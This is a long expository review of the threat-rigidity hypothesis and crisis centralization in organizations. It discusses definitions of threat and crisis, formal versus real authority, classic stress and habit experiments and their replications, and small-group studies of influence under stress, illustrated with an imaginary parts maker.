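# Threat-rigidity and the centralization of authority in organizations facing crises

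## Threat, crisis and centralization: the terms and what can be measured

The threat-rigidity hypothesis, from organizational psychology, holds that people and organizations under threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) set it out for individuals, groups and organizations in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. The crisis-centralization thesis, a related idea from the study of government, holds that government decisions move to the top in a crisis. Both ideas are harder to test than they seem, partly because "threat", "crisis" and "centralization" each have several meanings.

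Harrow Plastics, an imaginary firm, moulds dashboard parts in two plants and sells 60% of them to one carmaker. In a normal year, its chief executive hears from both plant managers, the sales staff, a few engineers and the smaller customers. Nine people meet every Monday to settle products and spending, and a plant manager can spend up to $50,000 on equipment without permission. In March, the carmaker tells Harrow that it is reviewing its suppliers and may not renew the contract in December. By May, the chief executive is relying on the finance director's cash forecast and the account manager's notes. Those three people now make the decisions, and a plant manager needs permission to spend more than $5,000. The three offer the carmaker an 8% discount because a discount saved the contract in 2009.

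Harrow shows all three predicted changes. Restriction of information means using fewer sources, channels and alternatives than before the threat. Constriction of control means that influence over decisions moves to fewer people, usually those higher in the hierarchy. The discount is a well-learned response, the habitual or previously successful action that the firm takes most readily.

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what the carmaker wants. If it wants a better price, the discount is the right answer, and three people can agree on it in an afternoon. But the discount won't help if the carmaker is switching to a recycled material that Harrow's machines cannot mould, and one of the plant managers who no longer comes on Mondays might have known that.

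### Threat and crisis

A threat is an event that people expect to harm something vital to them, their group or their organization. Managing Research Library's online glossary entry *threat perception*, following a 2005 article by Gilbert, defines the term as a sense of vulnerability to something negative that is likely to bring loss and is largely outside one's control. A firm that read the carmaker's letter as ordinary haggling would not be under threat in this sense, though its contract might be in just as much danger. So a researcher who infers threat from outside, say from falling sales across an industry, assumes that the managers saw the same danger.

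A crisis is narrower than a threat. Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008) collects several definitions. The political scientist Charles Hermann proposed in 1963 that an organizational crisis threatens high-priority values, leaves little time to respond and comes as a surprise. By surprise he meant that nobody had recognized the event might happen, which is a stronger condition than having no plan for it. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, writing about governments in 1993, kept severe threat and time pressure but replaced surprise with high uncertainty. Christine Pearson and Judith Clair (1998) described an unlikely, high-impact event that endangers the organization's viability, has unclear causes, effects and remedies, and is believed to require quick decisions. These definitions share a serious threat and short decision time, combined with either surprise or deep uncertainty.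 Harrow, with nine months' notice, faces a threat but hardly a crisis. If the carmaker had phoned on a Friday to cancel Monday's delivery, Harrow would face both.

A crisis therefore combines several conditions, and evidence that organizations centralize in crises does not establish which one causes the centralization. Three of these conditions are easy to confuse with threat.

The threat of a loss differs from an actual loss. In May Harrow still has its contract and can try to protect it. In January it may have lost 60% of its sales, and its managers may then behave quite differently from when they only feared the loss. George et al. (2006) accordingly treat threat-rigidity and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gains and losses, as separate theories that need combining. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*,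 isolate the effect of anticipated loss. They use a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside circumstances expose some firms to a danger and spare others, and find that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development more rigid.

Uncertainty is also distinct from threat. A firm entering a promising new market may be very uncertain about what will happen and feel no threat at all. If a customer has told a firm when and why it will leave, the firm faces a threat with little uncertainty.

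Time pressure is the condition researchers most readily treat as part of threat. Choi and Kim (1999), summarizing earlier work on groupthink (the tendency of a group to protect its agreement at the expense of its judgement), wrote of "external threat, particularly time pressure" as a cause of poor decisions. But Hermann reports an early study of the US State Department by the psychologist Dean Pruitt, which suggests that the two have different effects. The more a problem endangered American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to sign off on it and the more coordination it required, so danger did not obviously reduce the number of people involved. When time pressure rose, however, officials consulted fewer people. These were modest correlations in one department, and Hermann offered them as illustration rather than proof, but they are a good reason not to use a deadline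 as a stand-in for a threat.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Centralization is the concentration of decisions at the top or centre. Formal centralization concerns who has the right to approve, sign or veto a decision, while informal centralization concerns whose view actually settles it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, similarly distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and modelled how the two separate.

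In the model a boss has the right to overrule a subordinate who proposes projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, although he has no formal authority at all. Suppose e is 0.5. If the boss is well informed, with E at 0.8, the subordinate effectively decides 10% of the time. If she is busy and E drops to 0.2, he decides 40% of the time, and the rulebook has not changed. (In the full model e would rise as well, because a subordinate whom the boss seldom overrules has more reason to do his homework.)

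Written rules can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to measure centralization. When Harrow's chief executive cut the plant managers' limit to $5,000, she took on dozens of small decisions. If she now has three minutes for each, she will sign most of what she receives. Formal control has moved up, but real control may have stayed where it was or even moved down.

Urgency can have the same effect in a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the boss can investigate only after receiving a proposal, and each day of checking delays the project. If future profits are not discounted, the boss approves without checking when α/(1 − α) is at least h × T. Here α is the share of her best possible profit that she expects from the subordinate's favourite project, h is the initial rate at which checking would find the answer, and T is the time before the opportunity expires. If α is one half and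 h is 10% a week, she approves any project with ten weeks or less remaining without checking it. If more time remains, some checking is worthwhile.

Time pressure alone can push real authority down the hierarchy, while threat, if the threat-rigidity hypothesis is right, pushes it up, and a crisis involves both. The model is theoretical, covers only one boss and one subordinate, and leaves out fear, but it explains how a study of crises could find centralization, decentralization or no change even if its measurements were sound.

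Hermann used "contraction of authority" for any of three changes: authority moves to a higher level, fewer people or units exercise it (whatever their rank), or the same number of people have to exercise it more often. One of his examples was the US Patent Office, where staff with the power to decide applications were leaving while the backlog grew. This counts as contraction under his definition, even though no decision had moved to a higher level. Most later writers mean the move to a higher level, but a reader comparing studies has to check which meaning each one uses.

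In government, centralization can occur within one organization, as when a minister and two advisers decide what a whole ministry used to decide, or between levels, as when the national government decides what provinces or cities used to decide. 't Hart and colleagues separate both from a wider turn to strong leadership and emergency powers. These changes need not happen together. A national government can take over a flood response from the mayors and then run it through a large committee of ministries, which centralizes authority between levels but disperses it within the national government. Formal rules can also determine in advance whether a disaster brings centralization. In the United States, a presidential disaster declaration brings in the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and some countries write hierarchical coordination into the legal definition of a disaster. 't Hart and colleagues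 point out that in those countries it is a truism that disasters bring centralization.

The threat-rigidity hypothesis and the crisis-centralization thesis both predict a constriction of control. Threat-rigidity is the broader claim about behaviour because it also covers information and habit, applies to individuals as well as ministries, and requires only a threat. The crisis-centralization thesis concerns governments in full crises and includes shifts of authority between levels of government, which threat-rigidity does not address. Evidence for one is therefore at best partial evidence for the other.

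### Measuring control

Approval rules are the easiest to measure. Bloom et al. (2012) interviewed plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers and asked how much each could invest without prior authorization from headquarters. This measure would immediately show Harrow's drop from $50,000 to $5,000. A spending limit captures only formal rights, however, so the interviewers also asked where three kinds of decision were effectively made: hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. They scored each of these three answers from 1 (headquarters makes every decision) to 5 (the plant manager has complete power). Bloom et al. then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

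That is a survey of influence, and one weakness is that the plant manager is reporting on his own importance. Another is that a single interview can't show change. Testing whether a threat changes who has influence requires asking the same questions before and after the threat.

Researchers who cannot run surveys can study who took part in a decision. Pruitt counted the people consulted and recorded the ranks of signatories, and minutes or attendance lists can provide similar evidence for events long past. Attendance is a rough guide to influence, because some people sit through the meeting in silence and others settle the matter by telephone beforehand. 't Hart and colleagues caution that an official crisis centre is often no more than a meeting place for agencies with different priorities, with wide gaps between what the centre decides and what field units do.

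Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is an ambiguous measure of centralization because, as Aghion and Tirole note, subordinates do not make proposals they know the boss will reject. A count of zero could mean that subordinates decide freely or that they propose only what the boss will accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom decisions benefit and at who gets courted inside the organization, since people do not court colleagues without influence.

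Laboratory experiments can measure influence most directly. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, recruited 78 students at a US Navy technical school and told each that he was working with a partner of higher or lower rank. In each of 25 trials, the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's choice and then made a final choice. The experimenters had arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time and had picked patterns with no discernible right answer, so the student had little basis for deciding except rank. Their measure, P(s), is the share of disagreements in which a person keeps his own choice. Someone who disagrees with his partner 20 times and keeps his choice 12 times scores 0.6.

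To create stress, the experimenters told some students to expect tear gas during the task and said that only their own score would count for the team. If stress centralized authority, P(s) should rise among the higher-ranking students and fall among the lower-ranking ones. A fall in both groups would instead mean that everyone had become more willing to listen. Few field studies can distinguish these two patterns. The experiment is artificial, however, because two strangers looking at checkerboards have no budget, no shared history and no third colleague to exclude.

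### Whether organizations centralize, and whether it harms them

The descriptive claim that organizations centralize under threat could be true without the evaluative claim that centralizing harms them, and vice versa. Writers on rigidity often conflate the two, perhaps because the word "rigidity" itself implies a problem.

To test the descriptive claim, a researcher would compare control at Harrow in February and in May, then compare that change with the change over the same months at similar moulders whose customers were not leaving. Whether Harrow survived is irrelevant to this test. To test the evaluative claim, the researcher would need a measure of how threatened firms fared, and would compare those that centralized with those that did not. The firms in the worst trouble may centralize the most, which would make centralization look harmful even if it did no damage or helped.

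Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, measured delegation before the Great Recession of 2008, so the recession cannot have caused the differences in delegation between firms. In the hardest-hit sectors, firms that had already given more power to plant managers outperformed centralized ones, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because the comparison uses delegation before the recession, it does not show whether firms centralized once the recession arrived. It is evidence only on the evaluative claim, and the study includes the caveat that decentralization will be the wrong choice in many environments.

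The evaluative claim also needs a standard of harm. Pearson and Clair use the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 to show how much the verdict depends on that standard. A financial analyst could call Exxon's response a success, because the company could afford the costs. Many who study crises call it a failure, because Exxon had ignored warning signals, prepared poorly and showed little willingness to learn.

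Some of the founding work studied only the harm that crises do to organizations. Hermann noted that a crisis can unite an organization and prompt useful innovation, or can damage it badly, but he confined his article to the damage. Later reviewers are more cautious about calling responses to threat harmful. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, accepts that learned responses sometimes work and locates the danger mainly in large, unforeseen and new threats. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of more than four decades of threat-rigidity research, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) write only that familiar responses "may not be ideal", and they say researchers have yet to settle which threats cause rigidity.

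## How the threat-rigidity model was built, 1940s to 1981

In their 1981 article, Staw and colleagues assembled the threat-rigidity hypothesis entirely from existing laboratory work on people under stress, studies of small groups, and studies of organizations in crisis or decline. The laboratory work, most of it from the 1940s and 1950s, supplied two of the hypothesis's three parts, restriction of information and reliance on well-learned responses. The third, constriction of control, came mainly from the research on groups and organizations.

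### People under stress

In the classic demonstration of a well-learned response, Abraham Luchins (1942) gave people three jars of known sizes and asked them to measure out a particular amount of water. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems that can be solved with this rule, B − A − 2C, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 and the goal is 20. The rule still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20). So does the simpler A − C (23 − 3 = 20), but people who have practised the first rule tend to miss it. In its teaching notes on the task, the publisher Macmillan attributes this to a "mental set", in which people keep using whatever worked best in the early examples.

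With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the long rule (B − A − 2C) gives 42, and only A − C works. People who used the long rule to get 20 units wasted some pouring but still reached the goal, while those who cannot drop it here fail. Harrow Plastics, the imaginary parts maker that offered a discount when a carmaker threatened to leave, might likewise have chosen a wasteful solution that works or one that doesn't work at all.

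Luchins's participants fell into the habit without any threat. Emory Cowen (1952) gave similar jar problems to people under different degrees of psychological stress and found that those under more stress solved them more rigidly. A later jar experiment with 172 people, *Personal Need for Structure, the Einstellung Task, and the Effects of Stress*, suggests that the effect depends on the person. People with a stronger need for structure were more likely to develop a mental set under stress, but the trait made no significant difference without stress. It did not predict perseveration, or sticking with an old method, in either condition. Forming a habit and failing to abandon it therefore seem to be partly separate, and the threat-rigidity hypothesis is mainly about failing to abandon the habit.

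*The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) reviewed about 60 studies, on subjects ranging from food-deprived rats to typists and telegraph operators, and concluded that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues an individual uses. In some experiments, people tracked a moving target while monitoring signals off to the side. High arousal improved their tracking but made them worse at catching the side signals. Easterbrook argued that they had as much attention as before but concentrated it on the main task. Arousal therefore helps when all the relevant information is central to the task and harms when the solution depends on peripheral information. At Harrow, a plant manager's remark about recycled material is peripheral compared with the cash forecast, at least until the carmaker changes its specification.

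In *Social Facilitation* (1965), Robert Zajonc tried to explain why an audience improves some performances and spoils others. He argued that the presence of other people raises arousal, and that arousal strengthens the dominant response, the one a person is already most likely to give. An audience therefore helps people with a task they have mastered and hinders them while they are still learning it, when their dominant response is often wrong.

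Zajonc drew on an older theory in which the pull of a response equals its habit strength multiplied by the person's level of drive, or arousal. Suppose an old method has a habit strength of 0.5 and a better new one 0.3. With drive at 1, the old method's pull is stronger by 0.2, and if drive doubles, the difference grows to 0.4. The person has learned nothing new, but if random fluctuations of a fixed size also affect each choice, they will now choose the new method less often.

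Easterbrook's account covers what people notice and Zajonc's covers what they do, but both imply that arousal is helpful in familiar situations and harmful in new ones. Neither researcher studied threat in the sense that matters for organizations, because a hungry rat or a student with an audience is aroused without having to judge an uncertain danger, such as whether a customer will leave.

### Organizations in crisis

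Charles Hermann developed his 1963 model out of an interest in how foreign ministries react to international crises. He used 14 linked propositions to trace how a crisis damages an organization. In the model, a crisis has four direct effects: members withdraw from their work, existing conflicts get worse, the organization uses fewer communication channels, and authority contracts. Withdrawal included absenteeism, resignations and missed deadlines. Withdrawal and conflict are more likely if the organization was poorly integrated beforehand.

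Contraction of authority then puts more stress on the people who still have it. They consult even fewer sources, come into conflict with other units, and may change the organization's standards or withdraw from their own tasks. Units that are in conflict with the leadership, or no longer hear from it, also withdraw and stop reporting to it. Losing these reports is especially dangerous in a crisis, because leaders facing an unfamiliar problem have to proceed partly by trial and error and can no longer see their errors.

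Hermann illustrated two parts of this chain with the French army at the start of the First World War. Under German attack, General Joffre and his staff held to their planned offensive and neglected field commanders who tried to warn them of an envelopment. At the Battle of Charleroi, the commander of the French Fifth Army, worried about his exposed right flank, withdrew his forces. He reportedly did not tell his superiors because he expected them to disapprove.

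The model also reconciles two observations about crises, that communication shrinks and that leaders receive more messages than they can handle. If an organization cuts its channels from ten to four, less information may circulate overall while each remaining channel carries more than anyone can read.

Some of Hermann's own evidence fits rigidity badly. When membership of the American Red Cross fell after the First World War, the organization took up public health as a new programme, rather than falling back on a well-learned response, and got through its crisis. Hermann also expected stress to increase conflict, but in one experiment small groups argued less as stress rose. He suggested, among other explanations, that mild and acute stress have different effects, so that a leader might delegate under mild stress and centralize under acute stress. If so, a study that used only one level of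 stress could find either result, depending on the level.

Carolyne Smart and Ilan Vertinsky (1977), in *Designs for Crisis Decision Units*, combined Hermann's contraction of authority with Easterbrook's narrowing of attention, four years before the threat-rigidity article. They argued that as a decision group shrinks, each remaining member feels more responsible for a possible failure, so stress rises and attention narrows. The smaller group also has to handle more reports, and copes by omitting, delaying or filtering some. Reports that come up through a hierarchy have already lost much of their content. Smart and Vertinsky cited the economist Anthony Downs's calculation that a six-level hierarchy might lose 98% of the information between bottom and top. Losing half at each of six steps would leave about 1.6%.

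Standard operating procedures also make organizations rigid, even without stress. They make communication easy and predictable by limiting what people can report and what each report means. When something new happens, staff may ignore it because it fits no category, or force it into a familiar category and carry out the usual response. Smart and Vertinsky saw two exceptions. Leaders can sometimes combine reliable routines in a new way, and an organization that expected to need changes may have designed its procedures to allow for them.

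They also distinguished the quality of a decision from its execution. A good decision is worthless if nobody carries it out, but units that fail to carry out a bad one may protect the organization from its leaders' mistake.

Most of Smart and Vertinsky's remedies had drawbacks. Outside experts can prevent a group from agreeing too early, but consulting them takes time and adds to the overload. A devil's advocate can become a token whose presence reassures everyone that they have heard the other side. For a large, centralized organization with a normally stable environment but little slack (resources beyond what current operations need), they recommended a separate crisis structure that leaders activate when necessary. A small organization used to constant change might do better to improve its general ability to cope.

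### The 1981 model, level by level

Staw and colleagues proposed that individuals, groups and organizations under threat all first restrict information and constrict control, and that these two changes together produce the well-learned response.

For individuals, the model relies on research on stress and arousal. A threatened person attends to fewer cues and produces the dominant response, as the work of Easterbrook and Zajonc suggests.

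According to the model, which draws on small-group experiments, groups under threat become more cohesive, support their existing leader and press their members to agree. They ignore solutions that diverge from the majority's and play down dissent, while influence moves to fewer people. Much of this may feel to members like loyalty and teamwork.

Organizations work with less information when overloaded communication channels leave their leaders relying on what they already know. Leaders also take decisions away from lower levels, apply formal rules more strictly and cut costs. Harrow's new $5,000 spending limit does all three.

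Staw and colleagues made two predictions about groups, and people who cite the article often leave out the second. They predicted that a group unites if it blames the threat on something external and expects to prevail. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted that cohesion falls, members dissent, control loosens, and the leader's position becomes insecure. If Harrow's managers think the carmaker has hired an aggressive purchasing chief who wants a better price, they will probably rally behind their chief executive. If they think the carmaker is leaving because the chief executive refused for three years to replace worn-out machines, they may want a new chief executive.

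The branch makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute. A researcher who finds that some threatened groups centralized and others loosened control can explain both results afterwards by guessing whom each group blamed. A fair test has to record what members believed about the cause, and about their chances, before control changed. Without that record, the two reactions could also cancel out in an average and hide the effect of threat. Organizations are harder to test because they contain several groups. Harrow's sales and plant staff may blame each other, in which case each group unites against the other and the firm as a whole becomes less united, much as Hermann described.

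Staw and colleagues used their model to reinterpret groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis had attributed largely to cohesion. They pointed out that all the cases behind his theory involved an external threat, so the threat may have started the process. They also cited an experiment in which, contrary to Janis's prediction, greater cohesion did not make decisions worse. But threat alone cannot fully explain groupthink either. Smart and Vertinsky noted that virtually the same group of US officials planned both the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many regarded as a model of rational decision-making. The officials faced an external threat both times, and the danger was greater in 1962.

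#### When rigidity helps

Staw and colleagues distinguished incremental change, in which past experience remains a good guide, from radical change, in which it does not. They did not claim that rigidity is generally harmful.

When change is incremental, a response that worked before will probably work again. Narrow attention keeps people on the variables that matter, and a small group can act before the opportunity passes.

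When change is radical, what an organization has learned no longer applies, and its usual response can make the threat worse. If the carmaker is switching to recycled material, the discount leaves Harrow with less money for the machines it needs. The threat grows, so the three people in charge consult even fewer colleagues and perhaps offer a bigger discount. Staw and colleagues called the effect two-edged because it increases both an organization's potential to survive and its potential to fail.

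The distinction is easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Threatened leaders consult fewer people, so an organization may lose the ability to recognize a radical change just when one occurs.

### From a person to a firm

Staw and colleagues acknowledged that the three bodies of research used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. For example, control in a firm can move from a plant manager to the chief executive, but an individual has no hierarchy for it to move through. Threat might mean a harsh remark about a test score in a laboratory study, or bankruptcy for a firm.

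The mechanisms also differ. Arousal is a bodily response, so a firm's managers can experience it but the firm cannot. Fear may narrow the managers' attention, but whether this leaves the firm less informed depends on how many managers there are and how much they attend to the same things.

Suppose that 20 facts bear on Harrow's problem, and that each manager independently notices a random 8 of them when calm and 4 under stress. The chance that nine managers all miss a particular fact is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, if they are calm, and 0.8⁹, or 13%, if they are stressed. For three managers, it is 0.6³, or 22%, if they are calm, and 0.8³, or 51%, if they are stressed. On these invented numbers, nine stressed managers notice more than three calm ones, and constriction of control does more harm than stress. Real managers are not independent, however. They may all be watching the same cash forecast, which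 would make a larger group less useful than the calculation suggests. Managers also have to mention the facts they notice.

A firm can stay well informed even when its managers are stressed. It can also be rigid when they are calm, as Smart and Vertinsky's discussion of standard procedures shows. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that arousal is the cause just because threatened firms repeat old strategies, nor can they use evidence about arousal to establish how firms will behave.

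If the individual and organizational effects can occur independently, an organization might be able to separate them deliberately. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, proposed a model of how individuals respond to threat and reviewed ways to design emergency systems around it. They recommended borrowing from high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, the aviation training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. They based this proposal on a synthesis of earlier work and did not test whether such training prevents rigidity. More than four decades after the original article, DeBode and colleagues were still calling for research on rigidity across levels and over time.

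### Stress and habits since 2009

Psychologists have returned to the idea that stress strengthens habits, with better-controlled experiments than those of the 1950s. They now distinguish goal-directed action, which people choose for its outcome, from habit, which a familiar stimulus triggers whether or not people still want the outcome.

Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, found a way to tell whether people are pursuing a goal or acting from habit. They stressed some participants by having them hold a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them. All participants then learned to choose symbols on a screen that were likely to deliver chocolate milk or orange juice. They ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, then chose between the symbols again without receiving either drink. Someone pursuing a goal should lose interest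 in the chocolate symbol after eating the pudding, whereas someone acting from habit should keep choosing it. Unstressed participants chose the symbol for the food they had just eaten less often, while stressed participants kept choosing it.

In a second experiment, published in 2010, Schwabe and Wolf applied the stress after the training and the meal and again found more habitual behaviour. That order is closer to the situation of a threatened organization, which learned its routines before the threat appeared. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022), Meier, Staresina and colleagues added evidence on the mechanism by finding that stress weakened the mental representation of the outcome and strengthened that of the response. In their review *Stress and multiple memory systems* (2013), Schwabe and Wolf described the shift towards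 habit as generally adaptive, which is close to the 1981 model's claim that rigidity can help.

The original experiments have not replicated well. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both as exactly as they could, with Schwabe's help and larger samples. They analysed 80 people in the first study and 95 in the second. The ice water raised blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol, and participants learned which symbols to choose. But stressed and unstressed people behaved alike, and neither group reliably distinguished the food they had just eaten from the other food.

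This is weaker evidence against the habit mechanism than it may appear. The unstressed participants were supposed to be goal-directed but were not, so stress had no goal-directed behaviour to disrupt. The meals may partly explain this. Average hunger in the first study fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, and participants lost interest in both drinks, not just the one that matched their meal. Smeets and colleagues concluded that the test of a shift to habit was no longer valid. They also suspected that the original effect was not very robust, and noted that only 20–25% of the people they screened met the original entry criteria.

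Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* because the habits they trained clearly affected behaviour. Their 129 participants first learned which key produced which colour for a set of pictures. Half then went through a stressful procedure, either a mock job interview with mental arithmetic or a test that combined physical and social stress. All participants then completed 784 training trials in which one key for each picture earned money or avoided a loss. In the final phase the payments stopped, and participants had to produce particular colours again, sometimes with the key they had just practised and sometimes with the other one.

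People were slower and made more errors when the task called for the unpractised key, which is a sign of habit. Stress did not increase either effect. The data were about five times as likely if stress made no difference as if it did, and the result held when the researchers compared only stressed people whose cortisol rose with unstressed people whose cortisol did not. This is good evidence that brief stress does not generally strengthen habits. It is less informative about a threat that arrives once habits are in place, because participants were stressed first, then learned the habits, and were tested later.

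Other experiments have found the shift only in people with low working memory, chronic stress, or a strong cortisol response. Zwosta and colleagues found no sign that chronic stress or cortisol made a difference, though they did not measure working memory. If such differences are real, an organization's reaction to a threat may depend on who is in charge and how long they have been under strain.

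Part of the difficulty is that habits are hard to produce in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce them in people, although long training reliably induces them in rats. Experimenters can also mistake goal-directed behavior for a habit. Someone who keeps working for food after a large meal may want to save some for later. *The evaluation of devaluation* raised this possibility and used money instead of food, making the devalued outcome a financial loss.

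The same mistake is possible with organizations. Harrow's managers offered a discount because they wanted to keep a contract and remembered that a discount had worked in 2009. They were pursuing a goal with an old belief about how to reach it, and the chocolate milk experiments don't show whether stress makes such beliefs harder to revise. Smeets and colleagues suggest that stress might leave goal-directed control intact but move short-term goals ahead of long-term ones. Smart and Vertinsky described that tendency in leaders under great stress in 1977, and it would also explain why a firm cuts its price today and puts off deciding about new machines.

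## Stress and influence in small groups: experiments since 1955

Small groups are the easiest place to test whether threat concentrates influence, because researchers can threaten some groups but not others and record who defers to whom. The centralization hypothesis, which applies the idea of constriction of control to small groups, predicts that under stress subordinates defer more to their leader and the leader listens less to them. The competing increased-receptivity hypothesis predicts that everyone, including the leader, becomes more willing to accept what others say.

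Both hypotheses predict that subordinates will defer more, so only the leader's behaviour can distinguish them. If the managers at Harrow Plastics stop arguing with their chief executive after the carmaker's letter, either hypothesis could be right, and the test is whether she also becomes harder to persuade.

Much of the early evidence concerned subordinates alone. Hamblin (1958), whose work Driskell and Salas reviewed, found that group members accepted more of their leader's suggestions under stress. Klein (1976) found that under certain conditions people in a simulated panic attributed more responsibility to their leaders. Both results are consistent with either hypothesis.

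Two other studies looked at leadership more directly, and they suggest that leaders become more receptive to others' views under stress. Lanzetta (1955) put four-person groups under stress and saw more opinion-seeking and general discussion, and less competition for the lead. Torrance (1967), who studied military teams, found that members deferred more to their leaders, but that leaders also felt more need to ask for others' judgements. However, a leader might ask for opinions without acting on them.

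### The tear-gas experiment

Driskell and Salas measured whether people acted on what they heard. In their checkerboard experiment, some of the students expected tear gas. The partner was a man on videotape, introduced as either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the students, or Seaman Webster, a man they outranked.

Without stress, lower-ranking students kept their own answer in 57.0% of disagreements and higher-ranking students in 73.3%. Under stress, these figures fell to 41.1% and 59.5%.

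If the centralization hypothesis were right, stress should have made the higher-ranking students more stubborn, but they gave way more often. Driskell and Salas found no sign that stress affected the two ranks differently (interaction test, p = .79). With about 20 students in each condition, they could have missed a small difference, but they would probably have noticed if stress had pushed the two ranks strongly in opposite directions.

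Despite this receptivity, the pairs were no more equal under stress. The gap between the ranks was .163 without stress and .184 with it.

Carelessness could also explain some of the decline. A frightened student who picked at random would keep his own answer half the time, so enough random picking would lower the higher-ranking students' rate from .733 towards .5 even if they listened to no one. Random picking can't take the lower-ranking students below .5, which suggests that they were following the lieutenant. The evidence for receptivity is therefore weaker for the higher-ranking students, the group that matters for choosing between the hypotheses.

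Driskell and Salas offered two explanations for the result. People who can't check an answer objectively compare it with other people's, and they may do so more when a mistake would have serious consequences. They may also want to share the responsibility. The second explanation is especially plausible here because the experimenters told the stressed students that only their own score would count for the team. Every stressed student heard this and also expected tear gas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of responsibility.

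The student's partner was on videotape, so he could not become frightened, argue his case or keep quiet, and his opinion appeared on the screen in every trial without the student having to ask for it. In a real team, the junior member has to speak up before even a willing leader can use the advice. Driskell and Salas described a flight-simulator study by Harper and colleagues (1971) in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take control.

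The pairs also had no third person to exclude, so influence could not move to a smaller group within the team. Driskell and Salas thought this might explain why their result differed from what others expected of organizations. The head of a large organization can consult only a few trusted subordinates, but the leader of a small team has nobody else to ask and so may listen to everyone.

Their other reservation was that the students could do nothing to stop the tear gas. A flight crew that handles an emergency well removes the danger, and people may behave differently when their performance affects the threat.

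### Teams that have to pass on information

Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, objected that tasks like judging checkerboards leave out the interdependence and complexity of real teamwork. He instead had three-person teams of civilians plan the evacuation of a group from hostile territory. The intelligence member knew which roads were safe, the logistics member knew their length and condition, and the operations member led the team. Messages arrived throughout the task, some useful and some just news from home.

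Half of the 26 teams worked under physical threat. They sat in a climatic chamber where the oxygen level stayed constant, but they believed that they were in a study of high-altitude performance and that the oxygen might drop to the level found at 6,000 metres. A physician explained the possible side effects, including vomiting and fainting.

Threatened teams opened fewer of the messages that contained relevant but hidden information, and reported a poorer overview of the situation. According to questionnaires, their leaders exerted more control and invited less participation. Members also deliberated less in their e-mails. The teams coordinated less well, forwarded fewer messages that a teammate had missed, and made many more errors in the evacuation plan.

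These are large effects. For leadership control, the average threatened team scored 1.17 standard deviations above the average unthreatened one, which would put it above roughly 88% of unthreatened teams if the scores followed a bell curve. With only 13 teams in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of a standard deviation to two. The evidence is stronger for leadership control, deliberation and errors than for opened messages, participative leadership and forwarding. The latter three results pass the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction.

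Kamphuis cited Gladstein and Reilly (1985), who used a management game called Tycoon, as earlier support for the restriction of information in the model, and Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989) as earlier support for the constriction of control. Finding both in the same teams is more useful because it shows that they can occur together.

The result from the evacuation teams also counts against Driskell and Salas's explanation of their own result. Their explanation implies that the evacuation leaders should have listened more, because the teams were small and the leader had no other source for what the other two members knew. Instead, the leaders became more controlling.

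The effort needed to get information from others may explain the difference better. In the checkerboard task, participants saw their partner's answer without having to ask, and accepting it took no effort. An evacuation leader had to ask for information, wait for it and fit it into a plan while more messages came in. A person under stress could easily ask fewer questions but accept more of the answers they receive. Driskell and Salas measured acceptance, while Kamphuis measured discussion and control, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Nobody has shown that this explanation is correct, but a researcher could test it by making people wait or pay to see a partner's answer.

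An earlier experiment suggests that stress also makes people think less about the team. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, proposed that stress narrows attention in teams as it does in individuals, so that members concentrate on their own part of the work and lose sight of the whole. They found that stress narrowed team perspective, and that teams with a narrower perspective performed worse. When they controlled for perspective, the effect of stress on performance became much weaker, which is consistent with lost perspective accounting for much of the damage.

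Rigidity can also arise without a leader taking over. At Harrow, the account manager might fail to pass on a remark about recycled material because he is worrying about his own sales figures. The chief executive would then know less even if she had kept all nine people in the Monday meeting.

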